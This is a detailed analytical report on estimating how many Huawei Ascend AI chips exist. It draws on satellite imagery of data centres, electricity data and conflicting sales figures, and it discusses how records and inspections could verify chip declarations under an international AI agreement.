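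Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity by measuring the unit, counting its fans and comparing it with the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 MW for seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Errors are much larger if an analyst mistakes one kind of equipment for another. Epoch initially estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because it had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

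### Huawei's site in Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Cottier and Bye of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

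Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a satellite records different colours a moment apart and the fan moves in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has figures for each building:

| Building | In operation by | IT power (MW) | H100e |
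|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 | 23,000 |

These add up to 216 MW, not 286 MW, because Epoch assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area. The three buildings in operation use 170 MW. Every ten percentage points of occupancy represent about 15,000 chips, and satellite images don't show how full the racks are.

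Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings contain 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. To choose the chip models, they took Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that each building received whatever Huawei had been selling four months earlier.

This limits how useful Horinger is for checking those sales estimates. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the site would have used about 11% of them. That share is plausible for one of the country's largest data centres, but the share would also be plausible if Huawei had sold half or twice as many.

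Adding up the large sites does not give a national total either. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. If each of the three held 113,000 Ascends, they would account for less than a quarter of the 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs sold by March. The rest must be in smaller or undiscovered sites, in storage, or nonexistent because the sales estimate is too high.

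### How power per chip changes the count

Cottier and Bye derived only power from the images, and different chips deliver very different amounts of computing for the same power. The table shows what Horinger's 170 MW could run.

| Chip | IT power per chip (kW) | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 113,000 | 87,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.8 | 96,000 | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 | 133,000 | 133,000 |
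| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 2.1 | 81,000 | 201,000 |

The 910C's value is Horinger's power divided by its estimated number of chips, and the 950DT's comes from Epoch AI's forecast for a sixth building there. The H100's value is the chip's own 700 watts multiplied by 1.82, the factor for server and network equipment in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The last row uses Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e according to Epoch AI.

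An analyst who knew only the electrical power could make a reasonable estimate of the number of chips, between 81,000 and 133,000, but their total computing power could vary by a factor of four. Even if the chips are 910Cs, the count depends on how much power each one uses. There would be 142,000 chips at 1.2 kW each, but only 85,000 at 2 kW.

The estimate also depends on which power figure the analyst uses. The capacity of a whole facility, including cooling, is 20% to 50% higher than its IT power. Its average power draw is lower, typically 60% to 80% of capacity. If a meter at Horinger showed 70% of IT capacity and the analyst divided that reading by 1.5 kW per chip, the result would be 79,000 chips instead of 113,000.

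### Announced power and electricity statistics

Announced capacity can be many times larger than what is running. The energy company Envision opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited in September and reported a plan for up to 800 MW of IT power and a finished first phase of 120 MW in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At 1.5 kW per chip, 2 GW could power 1.3 million 910Cs, and the first phase could power 80,000.

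The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1 GW data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Using all of that power would take about 670,000 Huawei 910Cs, nearly three quarters of the number Epoch estimates Huawei had sold by March, so the site's capacity is a poor guide to how many chips it contains.

National electricity statistics include sites that nobody has found on satellite images. According to CAICT, China's computing facilities used 170 billion kWh in 2025, an average of 19 GW. A 910C needs about 2.1 kW, including 40% added for cooling and other overheads, so that much electricity could run nine million of them. This upper limit on the number of chips is too high to be useful because most of the electricity goes to ordinary servers.

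The growth in consumption is more informative. The China Electricity Council reported in September 2026 that internet data services had used more than 60 billion kWh so far that year, over 40% more than in the same period of 2025. If the figure covers January to August, the increase averages 2.9 GW, enough to run about 1.4 million 910Cs, or 1.1 million H100e, at full power. The official total for AI computing rose by 1.4 million H100e between June 2025 and June 2026. These two H100e figures are close, so the electricity data give no sign of a large unregistered stock. But some AI data centres may be counted under other categories of electricity use, and the statistics could omit a military site.

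### Chips that outsiders miss

Demand estimates and satellite surveys would not detect stored chips, which use no electricity and need no cooling. At Epoch's estimated production rate for 2026, the four-month lag alone means about 500,000 Ascends are on their way to a data centre at any time. A government that wanted a hidden reserve could keep many more in warehouses.

Small sites are nearly as hard to find. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs needs only about 15 MW, and ten such clusters could hold nearly as many chips as Horinger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings or city sites without the usual visible features. Epoch warns that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of computing power. Its database covers an estimated 46% (range 30% to 79%)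 of the world's deployed AI computing, and most of the sites are American.

Some large data centres also lack the usual cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power. A government might accept the extra cost to hide a data centre, but it would still need a power supply and a way to release the heat.

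Outsiders can't see which chips a data centre contains, even when its location is well known. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the chips aren't visible but considers the images useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Knowing who owns a data centre can help identify its chips, since one that Huawei built for itself almost certainly contains Ascends. Ownership helps much less when a property company rents space to several internet firms, which may use Nvidia chips, Ascends or both.

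DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia shows how much evidence from data centres depends on other sources. Outsiders know about its 160,000 950DTs only from people familiar with the plan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would take half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so confirming it would be a good test of the memory estimates. Satellite images could show whether the finished site has enough cooling for the roughly 285 MW of IT power the cluster would need. But the same cooling would also suit about 135,000 of Nvidia's B200s, each with more than four times the computing power of a 950DT.

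## How far the published totals disagree, and how accurate such estimates have been

Cottier and Bye had to assume which Ascend models Huawei had been selling to convert Horinger's power supply into a number of chips. Published totals for Huawei's Ascend sales in 2025 range from at most 200,000 chips to one million. Converting the figures to the same unit removes part of the gap, but a large part remains.

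### The totals side by side

Epoch AI collected figures for its chip sales database from the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 36Kr, the brokerage Bernstein and others. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Bloomberg got its figures from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The Wire China reviewed a report that Nvidia gave the US government in 2025, and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) covers IDC's count of cards shipped in 2025. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) repeats two early press figures. The newer figures for 2026 include a Huawei plan reported by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) and a forecast for all Chinese vendors in DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026).

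| Year | Source | Date | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Financial Times | 2025 | 200,000 910Bs | After the fact |
| 2024 | 36Kr | – | 400,000 910Bs | After the fact |
| 2024 | Bernstein | – | 450,000 910Bs | Analysts' estimate |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 507,000 chips shipped | After the fact |
| 2024 | Nvidia | 2025 | 200,000 to 450,000 chips sold | Collected from others |
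| 2024 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 450,000 chips | Synthesis after the fact |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Forecast of capacity |
| 2025 | Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 400,000 chips | Reported target |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | Sept 2025 | 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | Huawei's projection |
| 2025 | Bernstein | – | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs | Analysts' estimate |
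| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 805,000 chips | Forecast |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million chips | Forecast |
| 2025 | McGuire | Dec 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 910Cs | Median and high scenarios |
| 2025 | IDC | April 2026 | 812,000 chips shipped | After the fact |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 chips | Synthesis after the fact |
| 2026 | JP Morgan | – | 800,000 to 850,000 dies from Chinese fabs | Forecast |
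| 2026 | Bloomberg | Sept 2025 | 700,000 chips; up to 1.6 million dies | Target |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Forecast with Chinese HBM only |
| 2026 | US officials | Dec 2025 | "A few million" 910Cs | Forecast of capacity |
| 2026 | McGuire | Dec 2025 | 1 million or 2 million chips | Median and high scenarios |
| 2026 | RTHK | March 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | Huawei's plan |
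| 2026 | DIGITIMES | April 2026 | More than 1.06 million chips | Forecast |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million chips shipped | Huawei's expectation |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Forecast |

### Dies mistaken for chips

Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and gave a total of up to a million dies. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have had up to 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's. Treating the 300,000 910Cs as all of Huawei's Ascend chips would then leave out more than half of them.

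For 2026 the danger is overcounting. Huawei's target was 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

Bloomberg's sources gave a total of 1.6 million dies, which is only 700,000 chips, while Epoch AI's total is 1.5 million chips. The two totals would seem to agree if the 1.6 million were misread as chips. Epoch's chips all have two dies, so they need three million dies, but most of these are the 950's, which are smaller than the 910C's. If Bloomberg's dies are all as large as the 910C's, Epoch's total requires only about a third more silicon than Bloomberg's.

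JP Morgan's forecast of 800,000 to 850,000 units also looks lower than it is, because its analysts counted in units of a 700 mm² die. The forecast covers the same area as 1.4 to 1.5 million of the 950's smaller dies. That would be enough for 700,000 to 740,000 of these chips before packaging losses, close to the number of 950PRs that Huawei planned.

McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a capacity of 1.5 million dies in 2025, but probably mistook chips for dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast about 2.5 million dies from SMIC, enough for 1.5 million chips.

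### Plans, shipments and memory

Several of the figures are company plans, which can slip. According to RTHK, the insiders who told reporters about the 750,000 950PRs said in March 2026 that mass production would begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. Shipping them all in six months would require 125,000 a month, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Huawei averaged about 67,000 Ascends of all kinds a month in 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 total of 1.5 million assumes the whole plan succeeds, and it dates mass production to the first quarter. A two-month delay at the planned rate would cut that total to 1.25 million.

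Bloomberg's die counts include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so they measure how many Huawei could use in a year rather than how many SMIC made that year.

Memory explains the widest gap in the table. The low forecast by Patel and colleagues covers only chips with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's figure for those is similar, at 240,000. Epoch's total is six times as high because it includes chips that use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. The "few million" 910Cs that US officials reportedly expected would require far more HBM than either group thinks Huawei has. The officials may have estimated how many dies SMIC could make without considering whether Huawei had enough memory for them.

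Market research firms also define AI chips differently. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 for 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million. If DIGITIMES's 2025 total includes 800,000 Huawei chips, only about 100,000 remain for all other Chinese vendors, but Cambricon alone sold 110,000 Siyuan 590s. DIGITIMES therefore either has a lower figure for Huawei or excludes some of these chips.

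As in 2024, IDC's total probably includes many weaker cards. IDC puts Nvidia's total in China at 2.2 million cards for 2025, about five times the number of H20s Nvidia sold there in the spring. Smuggling probably explains only part of the difference. IDC's figure of 812,000 for Huawei may also include some weak cards.

### What the Commerce Department counted

The lowest figure for 2025 came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told Congress in early June that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce describes these as the kind used in AI training or smartphones, but Lutnick cannot have meant to include phone chips, since Huawei alone ships about 33 million products with Kirin chips a year.

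A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler whether the figure covered Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for 2025 would be at or below 200,000, according to Zafar in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler's answer made clear that the figure covered Huawei, but not whether it included chips with foreign parts.

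Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China, but this is unlikely if the memory also had to be Chinese. CXMT reached 5,000 HBM wafers a month only at the end of 2025. Even a full year at that rate, with the yields and dies per wafer assumed earlier for CXMT, would supply enough memory for only about 92,000 910Cs. Kessler's "at or below" 200,000 would technically include that number, but 200,000 would be an oddly high ceiling for it.

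A count of chips with SMIC's logic dies and memory from any source fits better. To make 200,000 910Cs with a quarter lost in packaging, Huawei would need about 533,000 good dies. CSIS's sources said SMIC got 16 fully working dies from each wafer, so it would have to process about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of the 7 nm output they reported. That agrees with Patel and colleagues' view that Ascend got a small share of SMIC's capacity. The word "capacity" also supports this reading, because TSMC had already made the dies in Huawei's stockpile, so they needed no capacity at a Chinese factory.

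A third possible explanation is that the figure came from Huawei's customers. According to Gulf News, Huawei had told customers that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. The matching number may be a coincidence, but an official who relied on customers' reports would have missed the reserved chips and every 910B.

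As a total for all Ascends, 200,000 is almost certainly too low. Patel and colleagues call it "significantly off the mark". Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of imported and smuggled chips from the official Chinese statistics also leaves at least 700,000 H100e of Chinese chips at the end of 2025. If Huawei had shipped only 200,000 chips that year, all of them 910Cs, ChinaTalk's tally of Chinese chips would fall from 904,000 H100e to about 530,000. That would be consistent with the official statistics only if the import estimates were much too low.

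### Who had a reason to prefer a high or low number

Lutnick presented the 200,000 figure as evidence that export controls were slowing China down. Kessler was more careful and warned Congress against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Two days before the hearing, Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's chief executive playing down the company's abilities, saying that the United States exaggerated its achievements in AI chips.

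Six months later, the same administration had a reason to prefer a high estimate. It had decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, partly because officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. That would be at least ten times the capacity Kessler gave for 2025. The chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), who opposed the sales, doubted in a letter to Lutnick that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all" and asked for the evidence behind the decision.

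Nvidia has a more direct interest, because a strong Huawei supports Nvidia's case for selling in China. In its report to the government, Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025 and warned that Huawei could satisfy world demand. Lennart Heim, who studies chip policy, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could produce so many chips itself.

McGuire, who helped design the controls as a US official and wants to keep them, uses a median estimate of 400,000 for 2025. McGuire describes the high scenario of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire's argument depends little on the low median, since Huawei would have produced only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power even in the high scenario. SemiAnalysis also favours strict controls, yet it published one of the highest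 estimates for 2025. An author's policy position is therefore a reason to check an estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### How close similar estimates came

Huawei has never published a total that could settle the dispute, but other companies have disclosed figures against which to check analysts' estimates.

| Estimate | Estimated | Disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
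| Epoch AI, Amazon's Trainium2 to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Goldman Sachs, Cambricon in 2025 | 142,000 | 127,673 made | +11% |
| IDC, Cambricon in 2025 | 116,000 | 117,436 sold | −1% |

The Trainium2 error is the most relevant to Ascend, because Amazon's accounts had no separate revenue figure for the chip. Epoch AI instead used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data centres Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic held about a million Trainium2s. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2s that was. The estimated total of 2.5 million implies about 41%, while Amazon's disclosure implies about 74%, if the count for the two sites is right.

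A version of this model in Epoch's notes assumes that the two sites hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic has 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. It estimates a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The disclosed number is only just inside that interval. Horinger would be a much worse starting point for the same method, because it probably holds only about a tenth of Huawei's 910Cs.

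Analysts with better access to the supply chain estimated output of the same chip accurately. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. If 2025 accounted for about 80% of production to date, as SemiAnalysis's data suggest, the forecast implies a total of 1.375 million, within 2% of Amazon's figure. Nobody has published comparable data on how Chinese packaging firms divide their capacity.

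Nvidia's revenue figures kept the error in Epoch AI's total chip count small. Epoch AI put too many chips in the older Hopper generation and too few in Blackwell, but its total for the two was only 2% too low. This was not a blind test, because Nvidia's chief executive had already disclosed the totals, and Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices partly because of them, which brought its Hopper count closer to 4 million. Its estimate of computing power was 7% too low because it undercounted Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. Estimates of Huawei's computing power also depend on the mix of chips, because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B, and analysts disagree more about that mix than about the total.

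Goldman's forecast of 142,000 is 11% above the number of units Cambricon made and 29% above the number of Siyuan 590s it sold, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which of these Goldman meant to predict. IDC's near-perfect figure is evidence that it counted accurately only if it finished its count before Cambricon published its accounts, since otherwise IDC may have taken the number from them.

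These cases probably make estimates of this kind look more accurate than they are. The companies that disclosed their totals all publish accounts, which gave the analysts more information than they have about Huawei.

### How wide the interval should be

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025 runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about 15% below and 17% above its best estimate of 530,000. Those margins are roughly as large as the error in its estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and Huawei reports nothing comparable.

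The interval is also too narrow to include most rival estimates. The table converts them at 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.77 per 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | H100e | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | 616,000 | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | 555,000 | Yes |
| Bernstein | 390,000 | No |
| Bloomberg, with 400,000 910Bs added | 370,000 | No |
| McGuire, median scenario | 310,000 | No |
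| Commerce Department, if all were 910Cs | 154,000 | No |

Bernstein's total is only an eighth lower than Epoch's in chips, but more than a quarter lower in H100e, because it has fewer 910Cs.

Epoch's earlier figure for 2024 falls below the interval around its later estimate. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch, used the press figure of 200,000 910Bs, which is about 68,000 H100e. Epoch later estimated 180,000 H100e, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000. Huawei had disclosed nothing new between the two estimates, but Epoch had collected more outside estimates and given the low one less weight.

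 The past errors suggest a more realistic width. Without IDC's, which may not have been a real test, their typical size is a factor of 1.36 (the root mean square of their logarithms). If errors for Huawei follow a bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval would reach from the best estimate divided by 1.66 to the best estimate times 1.66:

530,000 ÷ 1.66 ≈ 320,000 H100e

530,000 × 1.66 ≈ 880,000 H100e

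Four errors are too few for a precise answer, and the one for Hopper did not come from a blind test. The largest error, for Trainium2, also has the most influence on the result. Without it, the factor falls to 1.22 and the interval narrows to 430,000–650,000, which is still slightly wider than Epoch's. The wider interval includes Bernstein's and Bloomberg's figures, and it seems more reasonable for a company that publishes neither chip revenue nor unit totals.

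### Why agreement among analysts is weak evidence

Several sources put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they share much of their information. Epoch AI says it prefers SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C because it is far more detailed than the others and SemiAnalysis knows the industry well. ChinaTalk's tally and the Horinger study rely on Epoch's figures. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about the 910C, all of them are wrong in the same direction.

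The estimates for 2026 share sources too, since Epoch AI's memory model also starts from SemiAnalysis's figures. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's report to the government contained no new modelling and cited SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, so it is not fully independent of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n analysts each have a standard error of σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the average of their estimates has a standard error of:

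σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

The correlation between the analysts' errors is 0 if they work independently and 1 if they all make the same error. Suppose four analysts' estimates average 800,000 chips, and each estimate has a standard error of 240,000.

| Correlation | Standard error of the average | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 600,000 to 1.0 million |
| 0.5 | 190,000 | 490,000 to 1.11 million |
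| 0.8 | 221,000 | 440,000 to 1.16 million |
| 1 | 240,000 | 405,000 to 1.19 million |

At a correlation of 0.8, the four analysts together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Adding more analysts who use the same inputs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of about 215,000.

Shared errors also widen the interval when an analyst adds up several years. Epoch AI's best estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to 710,000 H100e. The 90% interval for that sum would be about 615,000 to 820,000 if the errors in the two years were independent, because they would partly cancel, and 580,000 to 860,000 if they were fully shared. The wider interval is probably closer to correct, because Epoch relies on the same outside analysts and the same assumed speed for the 910C in both years.

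IDC's count of 812,000 is the best candidate for independent support of SemiAnalysis's 805,000. But IDC does not publish its method, and because it defines AI cards broadly, the match within 1% seems partly due to luck.

Huawei's revenue provides a check on the chip count that does not depend on SemiAnalysis. The Financial Times reported that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. Dividing the 2025 revenue by 800,000 chips gives only about $9,400 per chip. Blablová and Rahman put the price of the older 910B at about $16,000, and at that price $7.5 billion would buy about 470,000 chips. The 910C should cost more, which would lower the count further.

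Large customers may have got steep discounts, and chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud business may not appear in the revenue. If Huawei made 800,000 chips and kept a third of them, the share of 910Cs that Bloomberg's sources said it had reserved, it would have sold about 530,000 at an average of $14,000 each. The revenue is therefore consistent with 800,000 chips, but it fits a total between 400,000 and 700,000 more easily.

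## What declarations and inspections could add under an international agreement

Under an agreement to limit AI development, China would declare how many AI chips it had made, and inspectors could ask SMIC, CXMT, the packaging firms and Huawei for the records behind that number. Outside estimates would still help to spot a very large lie. But if those estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.66 in either direction, a declaration that left out a third of the chips could look plausible. Genuine production records could reveal much smaller omissions.

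### Records that have to add up

Each step in making a chip produces a count. The fab logs the wafers it starts and scraps, and testing machines record which dies pass. Memory makers invoice the stacks they deliver, and packaging firms log how many packages they assemble and how many fail. Because each firm's output is the next firm's input, inspectors can calculate one firm's figures from another's.

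Suppose a government declares one year of 910C production from one line. Each wafer holds 80 dies, and each chip needs two dies and eight memory stacks. These numbers are invented, but the yields are realistic.

| Record | Kept by | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Fab | 10,000 |
| Wafers scrapped during processing | Fab | 500 |
| Dies tested | Fab | 760,000 |
| Dies that passed | Fab | 304,000 |
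| Good dies added to storage | Huawei | 4,000 |
| Memory stacks used | Packaging firm and memory makers | 1,200,000 |
| Packages that failed | Packaging firm | 30,000 |
| Finished chips | Huawei | 108,000 |

Inspectors can compare these entries in four ways.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers with dies tested | (10,000 − 500) × 80 | 760,000 dies, as declared |
| Good dies with packages | (304,000 − 4,000) ÷ 2 | 150,000 packages |
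| Memory with packages | 1,200,000 ÷ 8 | 150,000 packages |
| Packages with finished chips | 150,000 − 30,000 | 120,000 chips, but the declaration gives 108,000 |

The last comparison shows that 12,000 chips are missing. The die and memory counts both indicate 150,000 packages, so the false entry is probably one of the last two in the declaration.

A more careful government would also raise the declared number of failed packages to 42,000. The account would then balance, with a packaging yield of 72% instead of 80%. That yield is believable because CSIS's sources put the real figure at about 75%. Inspectors could ask to see the failed packages, but the packaging firm could say that it had thrown away those from previous years.

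The government could also remove the hidden chips from every record. If it declared 274,000 good dies, 1,080,000 memory stacks and 27,000 failed packages, the figures would agree in all four comparisons again. The declared die yield would fall from 40% to 36%, but no outsider knows SMIC's yield well enough to dispute that.

The memory entry is the hardest to falsify if the stacks are foreign, because Samsung and SK Hynix keep their own sales records, which would show the 120,000 stacks missing from the Chinese records. If the stacks came from CXMT, the government could have both sets of records changed. The 950PR is even harder to check, since it probably uses a kind of memory that CXMT also sells for phones in much larger quantities. Comparing records therefore becomes less useful as China replaces foreign parts with its own.

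Inspectors have caught false statements by checking them against documents. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for filtering acid (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

### Past and future production in the proposals

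Researchers who design checks for AI agreements have mostly focused on chips not yet made. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes counting chips on the production lines of advanced fabs and tracking every wafer, die and chip to its final owner. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose that inspectors take samples partway through production to check for any required control features. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a registry of each fab's production volumes, chip specifications and sales. Fab inspections could also enforce a limit on chip production, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

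Existing chips are harder to count than new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced new chips, while millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. For the older chips, they rely on owners' reports, inspections of random samples and national intelligence. They also propose fab inspections to audit inventories and check claimed capacity, and they think inspectors could be ready in less than a year.

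The most detailed plan for existing chips is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would give each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e. Countries would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years.

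A cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. For Huawei's chips, this limit is stricter than the one on compute. Eleven 910Cs have 1,408 GB of memory and would have to be registered, although even twenty have less compute than 16 H100e.

To check the register, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, and letting foreign inspectors examine samples of them. These records would cover past Ascend sales, but not chips Huawei kept for its own cloud business or dies it stored. Inspectors would need the older fab and packaging records to find those. The draft provides for monitoring of memory and logic fabs, testing, packaging and assembly, but only for new chips.

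In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, six of which include tracking chip production and three of which include fab inspections. They believe governments can control new production because it depends on so few companies: TSMC for logic chips and packaging, ASML for EUV machines, and three firms for HBM. None of these companies is essential for a future Ascend chip. SMIC makes the logic dies without EUV machines, Chinese firms do the packaging, and CXMT is starting to make HBM.

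Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging domestic supply chain but still expect monitoring to be feasible. They suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. That test would miss the 950PR if it has no HBM.

### Checking chips against the register

Inspectors can check a chip register in two ways. They can pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, which reveals whether anyone has moved them. Or they can pick chips in a data centre and look them up in the register, which reveals undeclared chips.

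Small samples are enough in both cases. If a share f of the chips is missing from the register, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, 29 chips give inspectors a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% are missing, they need 299.

The formula only works if the sample can include undeclared chips. A government that wanted to hide 150,000 Ascend chips would put them in an undeclared building, so a sample drawn from declared sites could not include them.

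Old repair records might provide a better sample, because Huawei would have written them before anyone had a reason to hide chips. Suppose inspectors get the serial numbers of 200 Ascend chips that customers sent back for repair in earlier years, and 20 are not on the register. The register would then cover about 90% of the chips, with a 95% range of roughly 86% to 94%. This estimate holds only if the hidden chips were about as likely as the others to need repair, and nobody has removed them from the repair records.

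The United States could demand some of these checks for the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers methods that could be in place in about a year, including ways to verify that controlled chips are still in authorised locations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But US export rules give the United States no such leverage over Ascend chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, so inspectors would need the Chinese government's consent.

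### The comparison with nuclear material

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check these declarations with measurements, cameras and visits. Baker sees several similarities between nuclear material and AI chips. Both have peaceful and military uses, both involve governments as well as companies, and a verified account of either would help inspectors check compliance.

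Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one way, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Nuclear material moves through plants as liquid and powder, and some of it sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, so even honest accounts don't balance exactly. When the US Department of Energy published a history of its plutonium in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 tonnes out of about 111 tonnes, or 2.5%.

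The comparison with plutonium fails for past production. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and the same neutrons permanently change the reactor. Many reactors that made plutonium for weapons contain graphite with traces of boron. The isotope boron-10 absorbs neutrons easily and gradually disappears, while boron-11 remains. Scientists can measure the ratio of the two in graphite samples to estimate how many neutrons the reactor produced over its lifetime, and from that how much plutonium it could have made. This works even if the operator has destroyed its records.

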